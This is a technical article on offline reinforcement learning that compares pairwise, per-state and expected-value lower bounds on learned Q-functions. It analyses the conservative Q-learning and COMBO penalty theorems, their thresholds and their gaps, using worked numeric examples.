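# Per-state and expected-value lower bounds on learned Q-functions in offline reinforcement learning

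## Offline value learning and three kinds of lower bound

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. A program observes a situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and moves on to the next situation. In the usual online form, it learns by trial and error. In offline reinforcement learning, the program has only a fixed record of earlier decisions, made by some other rule, and has to estimate from it how well a new rule would do. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, name adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education as candidate uses, because nobody has an accurate simulator of patients, customers or students, and experimenting on real people can do harm.

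Q-values learned offline tend to be too high. Many methods therefore lower them deliberately, usually with a proof that the lowered estimate is below the true value. Some of these proofs hold for every action, some for every state in the data, and some only for an average over the states where episodes begin.

### States, policies and values

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of states s, actions a, a reward r(s,a), probabilities P(s′|s,a) for the next state s′, and an initial-state distribution μ0. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2025) gives a medical example in which the state is a patient's vital signs and the action is a treatment. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

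The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with later ones counting for less:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. If every reward has absolute value at most R_max, every return has absolute value at most R_max/(1 − γ).

The Q-function is the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

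Q(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ,aₜ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

The state value is the average of Q over the policy's own actions in that state:

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a)

The value of the whole policy, J(π), is the average of V over starting states:

J(π) = Σₛ μ0(s) V(s)

Q and V always belong to a particular policy, here the target policy π under evaluation.

Occupancy is the discounted frequency with which the policy visits a state-action pair, scaled so that the frequencies add up to one:

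d(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

J(π) can also be written as the average reward under the occupancy, divided by 1 − γ. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Oh, 2026) gives both forms. The second form shows that the value at the start, and any error in it, depend on everything the policy meets later.

Learning algorithms compute Q by repeating the Bellman backup, which sets the value of a pair to its reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

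(BQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s,a) Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′)

An exact backup leaves only the true Q-function unchanged. From any other starting guess, each exact backup multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so repeated backups converge to the true Q-function.

An offline learner cannot perform the exact backup because P is unknown. It has only a dataset D of transitions (s, a, r, s′) that a behaviour policy π_b produced. For each transition, it draws an action a′ from π at the recorded next state s′ and moves its current estimate Q̂(s,a) towards r + γQ̂(s′,a′), where the hat marks a learned quantity. Using the learner's own estimate to build the target is called bootstrapping.

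### Why fixed data inflate the estimates

Every part of that target except a′ comes from the recorded data. Training therefore never needs the value of a state outside the dataset, but it regularly needs the value of an action that the dataset does not contain, as *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) points out. After deployment, the policy may well reach new states too. Q̂'s values for actions outside the dataset are extrapolations. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) notes that training never directly minimises the errors in these values, and *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that estimates are least certain for unfamiliar actions.

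Extrapolation errors can be positive or negative, but a policy trained to maximise Q̂ tends to choose actions whose values are overestimated. Suppose a state has ten untried actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate is off by +1 or −1 with equal chance, independently of the others. The estimates are right on average, but the highest is +1 in 1,023 cases out of 1,024, and the policy takes an action with that estimate. Jiang and Xie describe the same effect in a multi-armed bandit, a problem with a single state where each action gives a random reward. The action with the best average in the data may be a poor one that was lucky in its few trials, even when the data contain plenty of trials of a good one.

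Bootstrapping then carries the error back to earlier state-action pairs. Suppose that in some state the data contain only the action "left", which is worth 1. The untried action "right" ends the episode with no reward, but Q̂ estimates its value as 5, so the improved policy goes right. With γ = 0.9 and no reward on the way, the state-action pair that leads into this state gets a target of 4.5, and the pair before it gets 4.05. The true value of both pairs under this policy is 0. The fit to the recorded transitions can still be perfect, so the training loss doesn't reveal the error. *SMAC* (2026) describes how the inflated targets can then reinforce the policy's preference for the actions whose values were wrong.

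An online learner would soon correct this mistake, because trying "right" once would return 0 and pull the estimate down. An offline learner can't try it, and more data of the same kind would not help if the behaviour policy never goes right. In Steier's terms, the learner inherits its coverage of states and actions from the behaviour policy and has to protect itself against the gaps. The usual protection is pessimism, which means choosing policies by a deliberately low estimate of their value.

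### Three inequalities

Let Q̂ and V̂ be the learned values for a fixed target policy π, with V̂(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q̂(s,a). Three different statements about these values are called "lower bounds".

| Name | Inequality | Where it holds | What may still be too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Q̂(s,a) ≤ Q(s,a) | every action in every dataset state | nothing in the dataset states |
| Per-state | V̂(s) ≤ V(s) | every dataset state | single actions |
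| Expected-value | Σₛ μ0(s)V̂(s) ≤ Σₛ μ0(s)V(s) | the average over starting states | single actions and whole states |

Published theorems usually guarantee these bounds only with high probability, because any method can fail on an unlucky dataset. *Conservative State Value Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2023) attributes the per-state bound to conservative Q-learning (CQL), which penalises the values of unfamiliar actions, and the expected-value bound to COMBO, which extends the penalty to states that a learned model of the environment generates.

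The pairwise bound implies the per-state bound. In any dataset state, multiply Q̂(s,a) ≤ Q(s,a) by π(a|s), which is never negative, and add up over the actions:

V̂(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q̂(s,a) ≤ Σₐ π(a|s) Q(s,a) = V(s)

Multiplying V̂(s) ≤ V(s) by μ0(s) and summing over states also gives the expected-value bound, but only if every possible starting state is in the dataset. Suppose one episode in ten begins in a state missing from the dataset, where the learned value is 50 too high, and the learned value is 1 too low everywhere else. The expected value is then 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 1 = 4.1 too high, even though the per-state bound holds at every state in the dataset.

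The condition is easy to meet when there are only a few states and the dataset contains complete episodes. If states are continuous, such as joint angles, a new initial state will almost never exactly match a recorded one. The implication then covers only the average over the recorded initial states, and any claim about new ones depends on how well Q̂ generalises.

The converse of each implication is false. Suppose π chooses with equal probability between two actions that each end the episode with a true value of 10, and their learned values are 14 and 4. The learned state value is 9, which is below the true value of 10, but the first action's value is overestimated by 4. Now suppose episodes begin with equal probability in one of two states, each with a true value of 10, and the learned values are 18 and 1. The learned average is 9.5, which is also below 10, but the first state's value is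 overestimated by 8.

How much a single state's value can be overestimated depends on its weight in the average. A state that opens one episode in a hundred can be 99 too high if all the other starting states are 1 too low. A state that never opens an episode has weight zero, so the expected-value inequality by itself puts no limit on its learned value. In long episodes, most states have weight zero. Similarly, the per-state bound doesn't limit the learned values of actions that π never takes. Either bound can also fail if the weights change. In the example above, a policy that always took the first action would have a learned value of 14 against a true value of 10.

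Setting Q̂ to −R_max/(1 − γ) everywhere satisfies all three inequalities but ranks no policy above another. A useful estimate must also be close to the true value, and a stronger bound makes this harder because an estimate that is slightly too high in one place can no longer be offset by a lower one elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues argue that evaluating and improving a policy typically uses only the policy's value in each state, so a bound on every action adds underestimation for no benefit. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, relax the bound further, giving up the guarantee for individual states in order to be less conservative. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, warn that too much pessimism can be as damaging as too little, since it can rule out good policies.

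### What "pointwise" means

The literature has no settled names for these bounds, and "pointwise" is the most confusing term. Kumar and colleagues use it for a bound that holds at every state-action pair, so a Q-function can fail to be a pointwise lower bound even when all its state values are lower bounds. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) follows that usage, as does *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) when it says that CQL's main theorem gives no pointwise bound on action values. Xie and colleagues instead use it for a bound on the value function that holds at every state, as opposed to pessimism only at the initial state. A reader who applied this second meaning to CQL's lack of a pointwise bound would wrongly conclude that CQL's bound fails in some dataset states.

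The phrase "in expectation" is also ambiguous. Kumar and colleagues take the expectation over the policy's actions within one state. Yu and colleagues take it over the starting states as well, which makes a much weaker claim in nearly the same words. *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* applies the phrase to the value of the best action in each state, which is a maximum, not an average. From here on, a "pairwise" bound holds for every action in every dataset state, a "per-state" bound holds for every dataset state after averaging over the policy's actions, and an "expected-value" bound holds for the average over μ0.

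### Why the difference matters

Estimating a policy's overall value is easier than estimating its value at each state. Jiang and Xie show this for ordinary, non-pessimistic estimation. Data that suffice for an accurate estimate of J(π) may not make Q̂ accurate across a chosen set of states. For that, the data must also cover where the policy goes from those states, under a stricter definition of coverage.

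Suppose 95% of a hospital's patients arrive stable and 5% arrive in shock. A treatment policy the hospital is considering has a true value of 80 for stable patients and 40 for patients in shock, for an average of 78. The learned values are 75 and 90, which average 75.75. The expected-value bound holds because the learned average is slightly below the true average. The per-state bound fails for patients in shock, so a doctor who looks up the learned value for one of them would see 90, more than twice the true value.

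## How a penalty in each backup becomes a gap in the value

CQL and COMBO change the Bellman backup, but the three lower bounds apply to the values produced by many backups. An identity connects the two by expressing the gap between true and learned value as a sum of the penalties and errors along the policy's future path.

### The identity

Suppose each update computes the exact backup, adds an error e(s,a) and subtracts a penalty p(s,a):

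Q̂_new(s,a) = (BQ̂)(s,a) + e(s,a) − p(s,a)

Here e is the backup error, which is positive where the data make the target too high. Let P^π be the matrix that averages a Q-function over the next state and over π's action there, so that BQ̂ = r + γP^πQ̂. Once the updates settle, the new and old values agree:

Q̂ = r + γP^πQ̂ + e − p

The true Q-function satisfies Q = r + γP^πQ. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

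Q − Q̂ = (p − e) + γP^π(Q − Q̂)

This is a Bellman equation with p − e in place of the reward. The gap is therefore the Q-function that π would have if it earned p − e at every step. Solving for it gives

Q − Q̂ = (I − γP^π)⁻¹(p − e)

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse is a sum over time steps, which *Bellman Residual Bracketing* (2026) writes out in its own proofs:

(I − γP^π)⁻¹ = I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …

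Each entry of (P^π)ᵗ is the probability that π, starting from one state-action pair, is at another pair t steps later. Written for a single pair, the identity is

Q(s,a) − Q̂(s,a) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ (p − e)(sₜ,aₜ) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a ]

The inverse has no negative entries, because probabilities are never negative, and each row sums to 1/(1 − γ). With no error and γ = 0.99, a penalty of 1 in every backup lowers every value by 100.

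Penalties of mixed sign can have a far smaller effect. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (2022) uses the same relation to compare a Q-function's Bellman error, the amount by which it fails the Bellman equation, with its value error. If the average absolute Bellman error is C, the average absolute value error can be anywhere from C/(1 + γ) to C/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99 the upper end is 199 times the lower, because Bellman errors of one sign add up along the path, while those that alternate in sign between two states mostly cancel.

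### Three sign conditions

Assume for now that the backups are exact, so e = 0.

If p(s,a) ≥ 0 at every pair, the gap is a sum of non-negative terms and the pairwise bound holds. This condition must cover every pair that π can reach, inside the dataset or outside it, because the gap at a dataset state also depends on the penalties at later pairs. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves the same bound without the inverse, for penalties at least as large as the errors. The gap at every pair is at least γ times the smallest gap, g, so g ≥ γg, and g cannot be negative when γ is below 1.

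For the per-state bound, average the identity over π's actions in the starting state. Every later action already comes from π, so only the average penalty in each state matters:

p̄(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) p(s,a)

V(s) − V̂(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ p̄(sₜ) | s₀ = s ]

If p̄(s) ≥ 0 in every state, the per-state bound holds even if some actions have a negative penalty (a bonus). By the identity, the gap at a state-action pair is p(s,a) plus the discounted average gap of the next states, and the second term is never negative under this condition. A bonus of 3 in one backup can therefore make that action's value at most 3 too high, however long the episode.

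The expected-value bound needs one more average, over the starting states. In terms of the occupancy d from μ0,

J(π) − Ĵ(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) Σ_{s,a} d(s,a) p(s,a)

where Ĵ(π) is the learned average. The bound holds if the occupancy-weighted penalty is at least zero. Because this is an equality, the bound also fails whenever that average is negative, so the condition is necessary as well as sufficient. Yu and colleagues omit the factor 1/(1 − γ) when they prove COMBO's lower bound and include it in their later analysis of policy improvement. The factor doesn't change the penalty's sign, but leaving it out makes the penalty look weaker against accumulated errors than it is.

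The conditions for the pairwise and per-state bounds are sufficient but not necessary. Suppose a state has an average penalty of −1, which is a bonus, and leads to a second state where the policy stays forever with an average penalty of 1. At γ = 0.9, the gap in the second state is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The gap in the first state is then −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8, so its learned value is still below its true value despite the bonus.

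### How large the coefficient must be

When backups contain errors, a penalty of the right sign no longer guarantees a lower bound. Suppose the penalty has a fixed shape scaled by α, so that the average penalty in state s is αu(s), with u(s) > 0. Let e(s) be the backup error averaged over π's actions.

The simple way to guarantee the per-state bound is to make the penalty cover the error in every state:

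α ≥ maxₛ e(s)/u(s)

The expected-value bound only needs the penalty to cover the error on average along the policy's path:

α ≥ Σₛ d(s)e(s) / Σₛ d(s)u(s)

The first threshold is the largest of the ratios e(s)/u(s), and the second is a weighted average of the same ratios, with weights proportional to d(s)u(s). The second is therefore never larger than the first. A rarely visited state with a large ratio can determine the first threshold by itself but barely change the second.

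This example has three states, A, B and C, and γ = 0.9. Every episode starts in A, moves to B with probability 0.9 or to C with probability 0.1, and then stays in that state. The last two columns show the true value minus the learned value, so a negative number is an overestimate.

| State | Occupancy d | u | e | e/u | Gap at α = 1 | Gap at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3.15 | 24.25 |
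| B | 0.81 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | −10 | 0 |

The per-state threshold is 3, set by state C, and the expected-value threshold is 0.74/1.055, or about 0.70. At α = 1, the value at the start is 3.15 too low, so the expected-value bound holds, but the learned value of C is 10 too high. Raising α to 3 removes that overestimate but makes the value at the start 24.25 too low. This reduces accuracy in every episode, although only one in ten reaches C.

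The simple per-state condition can be stricter than necessary. A per-state bound is an expected-value bound that holds for every starting state. Each starting state has its own ratio of occupancy-weighted averages, and the exact threshold is the largest of these ratios. In the example, the simple condition gives this same threshold because a path that starts in C never leaves it. In other problems, large penalties in later states can offset a penalty that is too small in an earlier one.

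Kumar and colleagues give two versions of the simple threshold for CQL. The main text uses the largest ratio, as above. The appendix multiplies the largest error by the largest value of 1/u, even if the two come from different states. In the example that product is 2 × 2 = 4, and at α = 4 the value at the start is 34.8 too low. In CQL, u(s) = 0 wherever π matches the behaviour policy, and if the error is positive in such a state, neither version gives a finite α. The expected-value threshold stays finite as long as the policy visits some other state where u(s) > 0.

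The lower threshold is hard to use in practice because it depends on the true occupancy of π and on the errors, and an offline learner knows neither. Published thresholds therefore replace the errors with worst-case bounds, which can be very loose. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, study the closely related bounds on how far errors in a model's transition probabilities can shift a value. They show that the existing bounds handle compounding probability errors poorly, which makes them too loose to be useful at large discount factors.

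### The bounded-value assumption

Both thresholds treat the error as fixed while α grows, but part of the backup error comes from the learned values themselves. Let r̂ and P̂ be the rewards and transition probabilities estimated from the data. Then

e(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ [P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)] V̂(s′)

The same mistake in P̂ does more harm when V̂ is large in absolute value. To limit it, Kumar and colleagues assume that learned values stay within ±2R_max/(1 − γ), twice the range of the true ones. Yu and colleagues use the same figure. With n(s,a) recorded samples of a pair, and constants C_r and C_T for the accuracy of the estimated rewards and transitions, they obtain

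|e(s,a)| ≤ [C_r + 2γC_T R_max/(1 − γ)] / √n(s,a)

By the identity, a larger α pushes the learned values down without limit, which can take them outside the range that the error bound assumes. So although the right-hand side does not depend on α, the bound does not guarantee that a large enough α will outweigh the error. For example, suppose the average penalty minus the average error exceeds 3R_max in every state. The gap then exceeds 3R_max/(1 − γ), and because no true value is above R_max/(1 − γ), every learned state value falls below −2R_max/(1 − γ), which is outside the assumed range.

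With ordinary values such as γ = 0.99, C_T = 1, C_r = 0 and 1,000 samples of every state-action pair, the error bound is about 6.3R_max. If the actual errors are small, a penalty large enough to cover this bound is more than twice the size needed to push the values out of range.

Later methods make the same assumption. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) claims a per-state bound when α is large enough, and bounds the backup error by a constant that does not depend on Q̂. *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) infers that the backup error is bounded from bounds on the errors in the estimated rewards and transitions, but this follows only if the values are also bounded.

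For tables of values, a different grouping of the terms removes the assumption. Subtract the two Bellman equations as before, but keep the estimated transitions in the matrix and put the true value in the error:

Q − Q̂ = (I − γP̂^π)⁻¹(p − e*)

e*(s,a) = r̂(s,a) − r(s,a) + γ Σₛ′ [P̂(s′|s,a) − P(s′|s,a)] V(s′)

With no penalty and known rewards, this is the simulation lemma, a standard result that Jamieson covers in a lecture on statistical reinforcement learning. The true V is bounded, so e* has a bound that does not depend on α. The new inverse has no negative entries either. A large enough α therefore gives the pairwise bound if the penalty is positive at every state-action pair, and the per-state bound if the average penalty is positive in every state. CQL's conclusion holds in these cases, although its published argument has a gap.

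The expected-value bound is harder to repair. In the regrouped identity, the average penalty must be positive along the path that π would follow under the transitions used in the backup. If that average is negative, a larger α raises the estimate instead of lowering it. In COMBO, Yu and colleagues mix the dataset's transitions with those of a learned model in each backup, but they show that the average penalty is non-negative only along the path π would follow under the learned model alone. They call the remaining error terms "independent of β" (their name for α), which is true only if the learned values stay bounded.

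### What clamping repairs

Kumar and colleagues write that if it is unclear why the learned Q-values should be bounded, one can clamp any value outside the range ±2R_max/(1 − γ) to the nearest limit. The error bound then holds for every α.

Clamping preserves the pairwise bound. The true Q(s,a) is inside the range, so a learned value below it either stays unchanged or moves up to a limit that is still below it. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) uses the same fact in a proof about optimistic estimates, where the inequality is reversed. *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding* (2024) proves that exact, unpenalised backups still converge to the optimal Q-function under clamping if that function lies between the limits.

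Clamping can break the per-state bound, because the bound relies on very low values for some actions to offset high values for others, and clamping raises the low ones. Suppose R_max = 1 and γ = 0.9, so the clamping limits are ±20. In one state, both actions end the episode with no reward, so their true values are 0. The policy picks the first action with probability 0.75, while the behaviour policy picked it 15 times out of 16. CQL's penalty is then −0.2α for the first action and 3α for the second. At α = 50 and with no backup error, the learned values are 10 and −150, and their average under the policy is −30, which is below the true value of 0. Clamping changes −150 to −20, and the average rises to 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5, which is above the true value. Any α above about 33 gives an overestimate here, so a sufficiently large α no longer guarantees the bound.

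A different clamp would preserve the per-state bound. The Q-values are first averaged over the policy's actions, and only the resulting state value is clamped, at a minimum of −R_max/(1 − γ), when it enters the next backup's target. This clamp cannot push a state value that was below the true one above it, because no true value is lower than this limit. It can still break the expected-value bound, which may depend on a very low estimate at one state to offset a high estimate at another.

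In *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025) build the limits into the backup. Their penalty grows with the spread of the current values across next states. Without further changes, this penalty can make a backup fall when a next state's value rises. This happens when that state has the highest value and a very small estimated probability, because raising its value then increases the penalty more than the average. The lower-bound argument only works if backups never fall when their inputs rise, so Zurek and colleagues cap the highest next-state values at a quantile before computing the average and the penalty. They also set the lowest next-state value as a floor for the penalised average. With rewards between 0 and 1, repeated backups converge to values between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), and the resulting Q-function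 is a pairwise lower bound with high probability.

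## Conservative Q-learning: bounds for every action and for every state

Kumar and colleagues add a term to the loss that trains CQL's Q-function. Minimising this loss produces the penalty in each backup, so CQL never subtracts one explicitly. They propose two versions. Their Equation 1 leads to the pairwise bound, and their Equation 2 leads to the per-state bound.

### The two training objectives

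Ordinary training minimises the squared difference between Q(s,a) and a target T(s,a), which is the backup of the previous estimate computed from the data. Equation 1 adds the average Q-value under a chosen distribution over actions, the penalised action distribution m:

α E_{s∼D, a∼m}[Q(s,a)] + ½ E_{(s,a)∼D}[(Q(s,a) − T(s,a))²]

Minimising this sum pushes down the Q-values of the actions that m favours. Equation 2 also pushes up the Q-values of the recorded actions:

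α (E_{s∼D, a∼m}[Q(s,a)] − E_{(s,a)∼D}[Q(s,a)]) + ½ E_{(s,a)∼D}[(Q(s,a) − T(s,a))²]

If the Q-function is a table, training can set each entry separately. Let π_b(a|s) be the fraction of the dataset's visits to s in which the behaviour policy chose a. Every term draws its states from the same dataset, so the weight of the state cancels, and under Equation 1 the entry for action a contributes

α m(a|s) Q + ½ π_b(a|s) (Q − T)²

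Setting the derivative with respect to Q to zero gives α m + π_b (Q − T) = 0, or

Q̂_new(s,a) = T(s,a) − α m(a|s)/π_b(a|s)

The ratio appears because a rarely recorded action has little weight in the squared error, so the same downward push moves its value further. Under Equation 2, the extra term contributes −α π_b Q, and the same calculation gives

Q̂_new(s,a) = T(s,a) − α [m(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1]

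The two penalties differ by α at every state-action pair. If episodes never end and both equations use the same α, π and m, the penalty-to-gap identity implies that Equation 2's Q-values are all α/(1 − γ) higher than Equation 1's. This constant shift makes the estimate less pessimistic without changing which action has the highest Q-value.

When episodes can end, the shift depends on how many steps are left. With T steps left it is α(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ), so Equation 1 in effect subtracts α from the reward at every step until the episode ends. This can make an action that ends the episode early look better than it is.

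### The pairwise bound

Let K be the constant in the error bound of the previous section, so that |e(s,a)| ≤ K/√n(s,a). Theorem 3.1 applies to Equation 1 with any m that gives positive probability only to recorded actions. With high probability, for every dataset state and every action,

Q̂(s,a) ≤ Q(s,a) − α [(I − γP^π)⁻¹ (m/π_b)](s,a) + [(I − γP^π)⁻¹ (K/√n)](s,a)

The proof substitutes the penalty p = α m/π_b into the identity and replaces the error with its upper bound. Q̂ is therefore a pairwise lower bound if the penalty is at least K/√n(s,a) at every state-action pair. If the backups are exact, the bound holds for any α.

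The target policy does not have to equal m, but m does affect how large α must be. Since n(s,a) = n(s)π_b(a|s), where n(s) counts the visits to s, the penalty covers the error at a pair when

α ≥ K √π_b(a|s) / (m(a|s) √n(s))

The actions that need the largest α are common in the data but rare under m. If m gives a recorded action zero probability, the penalty on that action is zero, and no finite α can offset a positive error for it. The theorem's stated condition allows this case, but the proof in the appendix assumes that m is positive everywhere. A policy that always takes one action is therefore a poor choice for m if the aim is to bound every action, while a uniform m avoids the problem.

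### The per-state bound

Theorem 3.2 applies to Equation 2 and requires m = π. The average penalty in a state, divided by α, is then

Σₐ π(a|s) [π(a|s)/π_b(a|s) − 1] = Σₐ [π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)]² / π_b(a|s)

Expanding the square on the right proves the equality, because both sets of probabilities sum to one. The right-hand side cannot be negative, and it is zero only when π and π_b agree on every action. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2021), in *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning*, identify it as the Pearson chi-squared divergence of π from π_b. Writing it as χ²(s), the theorem gives, with high probability and for every dataset state,

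V̂(s) ≤ V(s) − α [(I − γP^π)⁻¹ χ²](s) + [(I − γP^π)⁻¹ (K/√n)](s)

Here P^π averages over next states, and n is the number of visits to each state. With exact backups the last term is zero, and the per-state bound holds for any α > 0.

The value estimates for individual actions can still be too high. If the data contain one action 80% of the time and another 20%, and π picks each half the time, Equation 2 raises the common action's target by 0.375α and lowers the rare one's by 1.5α. The average penalty under π is 0.5625α, compared with 1.5625α for Equation 1.

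Kumar and colleagues explain that actions likely under the behaviour policy might be overestimated. More exactly, Equation 2 raises the target of any action that π takes less often than π_b does, so an action that π_b takes 80% of the time still gets a lower target if π takes it 90% of the time. They mention that a counterexample to the pairwise bound exists with three states and two actions, but one state is enough. If both actions end the episode, the action that π takes less often than π_b does has a learned value equal to its true value plus the bonus. With exact backups, no action's value can be too high by more than its bonus, which is at most α.

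Summaries of CQL often omit this distinction. *Strategically Conservative Q-Learning* (2024) presents the version of the objective that raises the Q-values of recorded actions, then describes the resulting Q-values as "guaranteed to be pessimistic". The guarantee holds only for their average under π, not for each Q-value.

The per-state bound also depends on which actions' Q-values Equation 2 raises. If it raised Q-values under another distribution ν instead of at the recorded actions, the penalty would be α(π − ν)/π_b. For the policy halfway between ν and π_b, the average penalty would be −α/4 times the chi-squared divergence of ν from π_b. This is negative whenever ν differs from π_b, so for any such ν the bound fails for at least one policy. The conference version by Kumar and colleagues adds that another ν can work if the squared-error term also draws its actions from ν. The average penalty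 is then α times the chi-squared divergence of π from ν, which cannot be negative.

### What the data must contain

Both theorems require the data to cover the actions that m penalises. If π takes an action that the dataset never contains in that state, the ratio π/π_b is infinite. The penalty also lowers that action's Q-value with no squared error to counteract it, so the loss for a tabular Q-function has no finite minimum. Kumar and colleagues assume for simplicity that the dataset contains every action in every state it includes. This is reasonable for a small problem with plenty of data, but with continuous states and actions, most recorded states appear once, with one action.

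The theorems make claims only about dataset states, but the inverse matrix depends on π's true path, which may leave the dataset. Kumar and colleagues set the error entries for unvisited state-action pairs to a very large finite number, at least 2R_max/(1 − γ), which weakens the bound at every dataset state from which π can reach such a pair. The published thresholds for α do not cover these errors because each threshold is a maximum over dataset states only. *Dealing with the Unknown* points out that nobody can bound the error outside the dataset from data that contain no rewards or transitions there.

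The regrouped identity from the previous section removes most of this difficulty, because its path follows only recorded transitions and successor states missing from the data affect only the bounded error term. The difficulty remains when a recording stops before the episode does, for example at a time limit, leaving a next state with no recorded action. The backup uses Q̂ at that state, but training neither corrects nor penalises the value there. In a tabular Q-function, that value stays at its initial setting, and if it is too high, the error passes back to earlier states.

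### Where no coefficient is large enough

For Theorem 3.2, the main text of the paper gives the threshold

α > K · maxₛ 1 / (√n(s) χ²(s))

The divergence is in the denominator, so the threshold grows quickly as π approaches π_b and is infinite where the two are equal. In a state with 10,000 visits and two equally common actions, if π picks the actions with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, the divergence is 0.01 and α must exceed K. With probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495, the divergence is 0.0001 and α must exceed 100K.

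In a state where π equals π_b, the average penalty is zero for every α, so CQL sets the state value to the plain average of the targets. Suppose all actions there end the episode, and the recorded rewards average 12 although the true average is 10. The learned state value is then 12 for any α. If the episode continues, penalties in later states may offset the error, but Theorem 3.2 does not guarantee that they do. The zero penalty is harmless with exact backups because there is no sampling error to offset. When there is sampling error, even one such state means that no finite α meets the theorem's condition, so the theorem no longer guarantees a lower bound at every dataset state.

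This is common. If a state has only one recorded action, the support condition forces π to take that action, so π equals π_b there and the divergence is zero. Read literally, the finite-sample version of Theorem 3.2 therefore gives no guarantee for a dataset with such a state. It is informative for small discrete problems where each state has several recorded actions and π clearly differs from π_b in every state.

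The main-text threshold is also too low for the error bound it starts from. That bound applies to pairs, and averaging it over π's actions gives

(K/√n(s)) · Σₐ π(a|s)/√π_b(a|s)

The paper replaces this with K/√n(s), a change described there as an abuse of notation. The omitted sum is never below 1, and with ten equally common actions it is about 3.2 for every π. The appendix uses counts of pairs instead, which is safer, but its threshold still contains the inverse of the divergence. The omitted sum is at most √(|A|(1 + χ²(s))), where |A| is the number of actions. The error bound therefore grows with the square root of the divergence while the penalty grows in proportion to it, so CQL's penalty easily covers the error when π is far from the data but fails to cover it when π is close.

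Training the policy makes the threshold move. Choosing the policy with the highest CQL value trades estimated return against α times the divergence, so a larger α pulls π towards π_b. In a one-state problem with recorded average rewards r̂(a), whose mean under π_b is r̄, the best policy is

π(a) = π_b(a) [1 + (r̂(a) − r̄)/(2α)]

provided α is large enough that no probability is negative. The average penalty α χ² then equals the variance of r̂ under π_b divided by 4α. Take two equally common actions with recorded averages of 12 and 8, a variance of 4. At α = 2 the policy picks the better one 75% of the time, and the average penalty is 0.5. At α = 20 it picks it 52.5% of the time, and the penalty is 0.05. Here a larger α covers less error, because "sufficiently large" in Theorem 3.2 refers to a policy that stays fixed while α grows.

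Several methods derived from CQL have the same problem. Zhang and colleagues reduce the pessimism by subtracting a baseline, the smaller of the divergence and a tolerance Δ, from the term in brackets. Their average penalty is zero in every state where the divergence is at most Δ, even if the policies differ there. Their theorem still requires α to exceed a threshold with this difference in the denominator, so the threshold is infinite in all those states. Kim and Oh adapt Theorem 3.2 to a mixture of π_b with weight λ and π with weight 1 − λ. The average penalty there is α(1 − λ)χ²(s), which is also zero where π equals π_b. They state the main result for all dataset states and leave the sampling-error terms to an appendix. *Dealing with the Unknown* adds a penalty for unfamiliar states, but the lower bound requires the size of this penalty to stay within a limit set by the smallest divergence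 in any state. If π equals π_b in one state, that limit is zero.

### The version that people train

Theorem 3.2 applies to the evaluation of a fixed policy. To learn a policy, one could run the evaluation to convergence, improve the policy and repeat, but Kumar and colleagues consider this too computationally demanding. They instead derive m from the current Q-function. In each state, m is the distribution that maximises the average Q-value plus the distribution's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads over the actions. The solution is m(a|s) ∝ exp(Q(s,a)), and the maximum is log Σₐ exp Q(s,a), a smooth approximation to the largest Q-value. Their practical objective, CQL(H), uses this soft maximum in place of the average under m in Equation 2.

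The derivative of the soft maximum with respect to each Q-value is m(a|s), so the penalty keeps the form α(m/π_b − 1). But m is no longer the policy whose value the bound concerns. Averaged over π, and divided by α, the penalty becomes

Σₐ [π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)] [m(a|s) − π_b(a|s)] / π_b(a|s)

This is positive when π and m differ from the data in the same direction, but it can be negative. For example, with two actions that are equally common in the data, π = (0.9, 0.1) and m = (0.4, 0.6), it is −0.16, so the update raises the state value.

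Theorem 3.3 rules this out by requiring π to stay close to m. Let ε bound the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any set of actions. Without sampling error, the bound holds if

χ²(m, π_b) ≥ ε · maxₐ m(a|s)/π_b(a|s)

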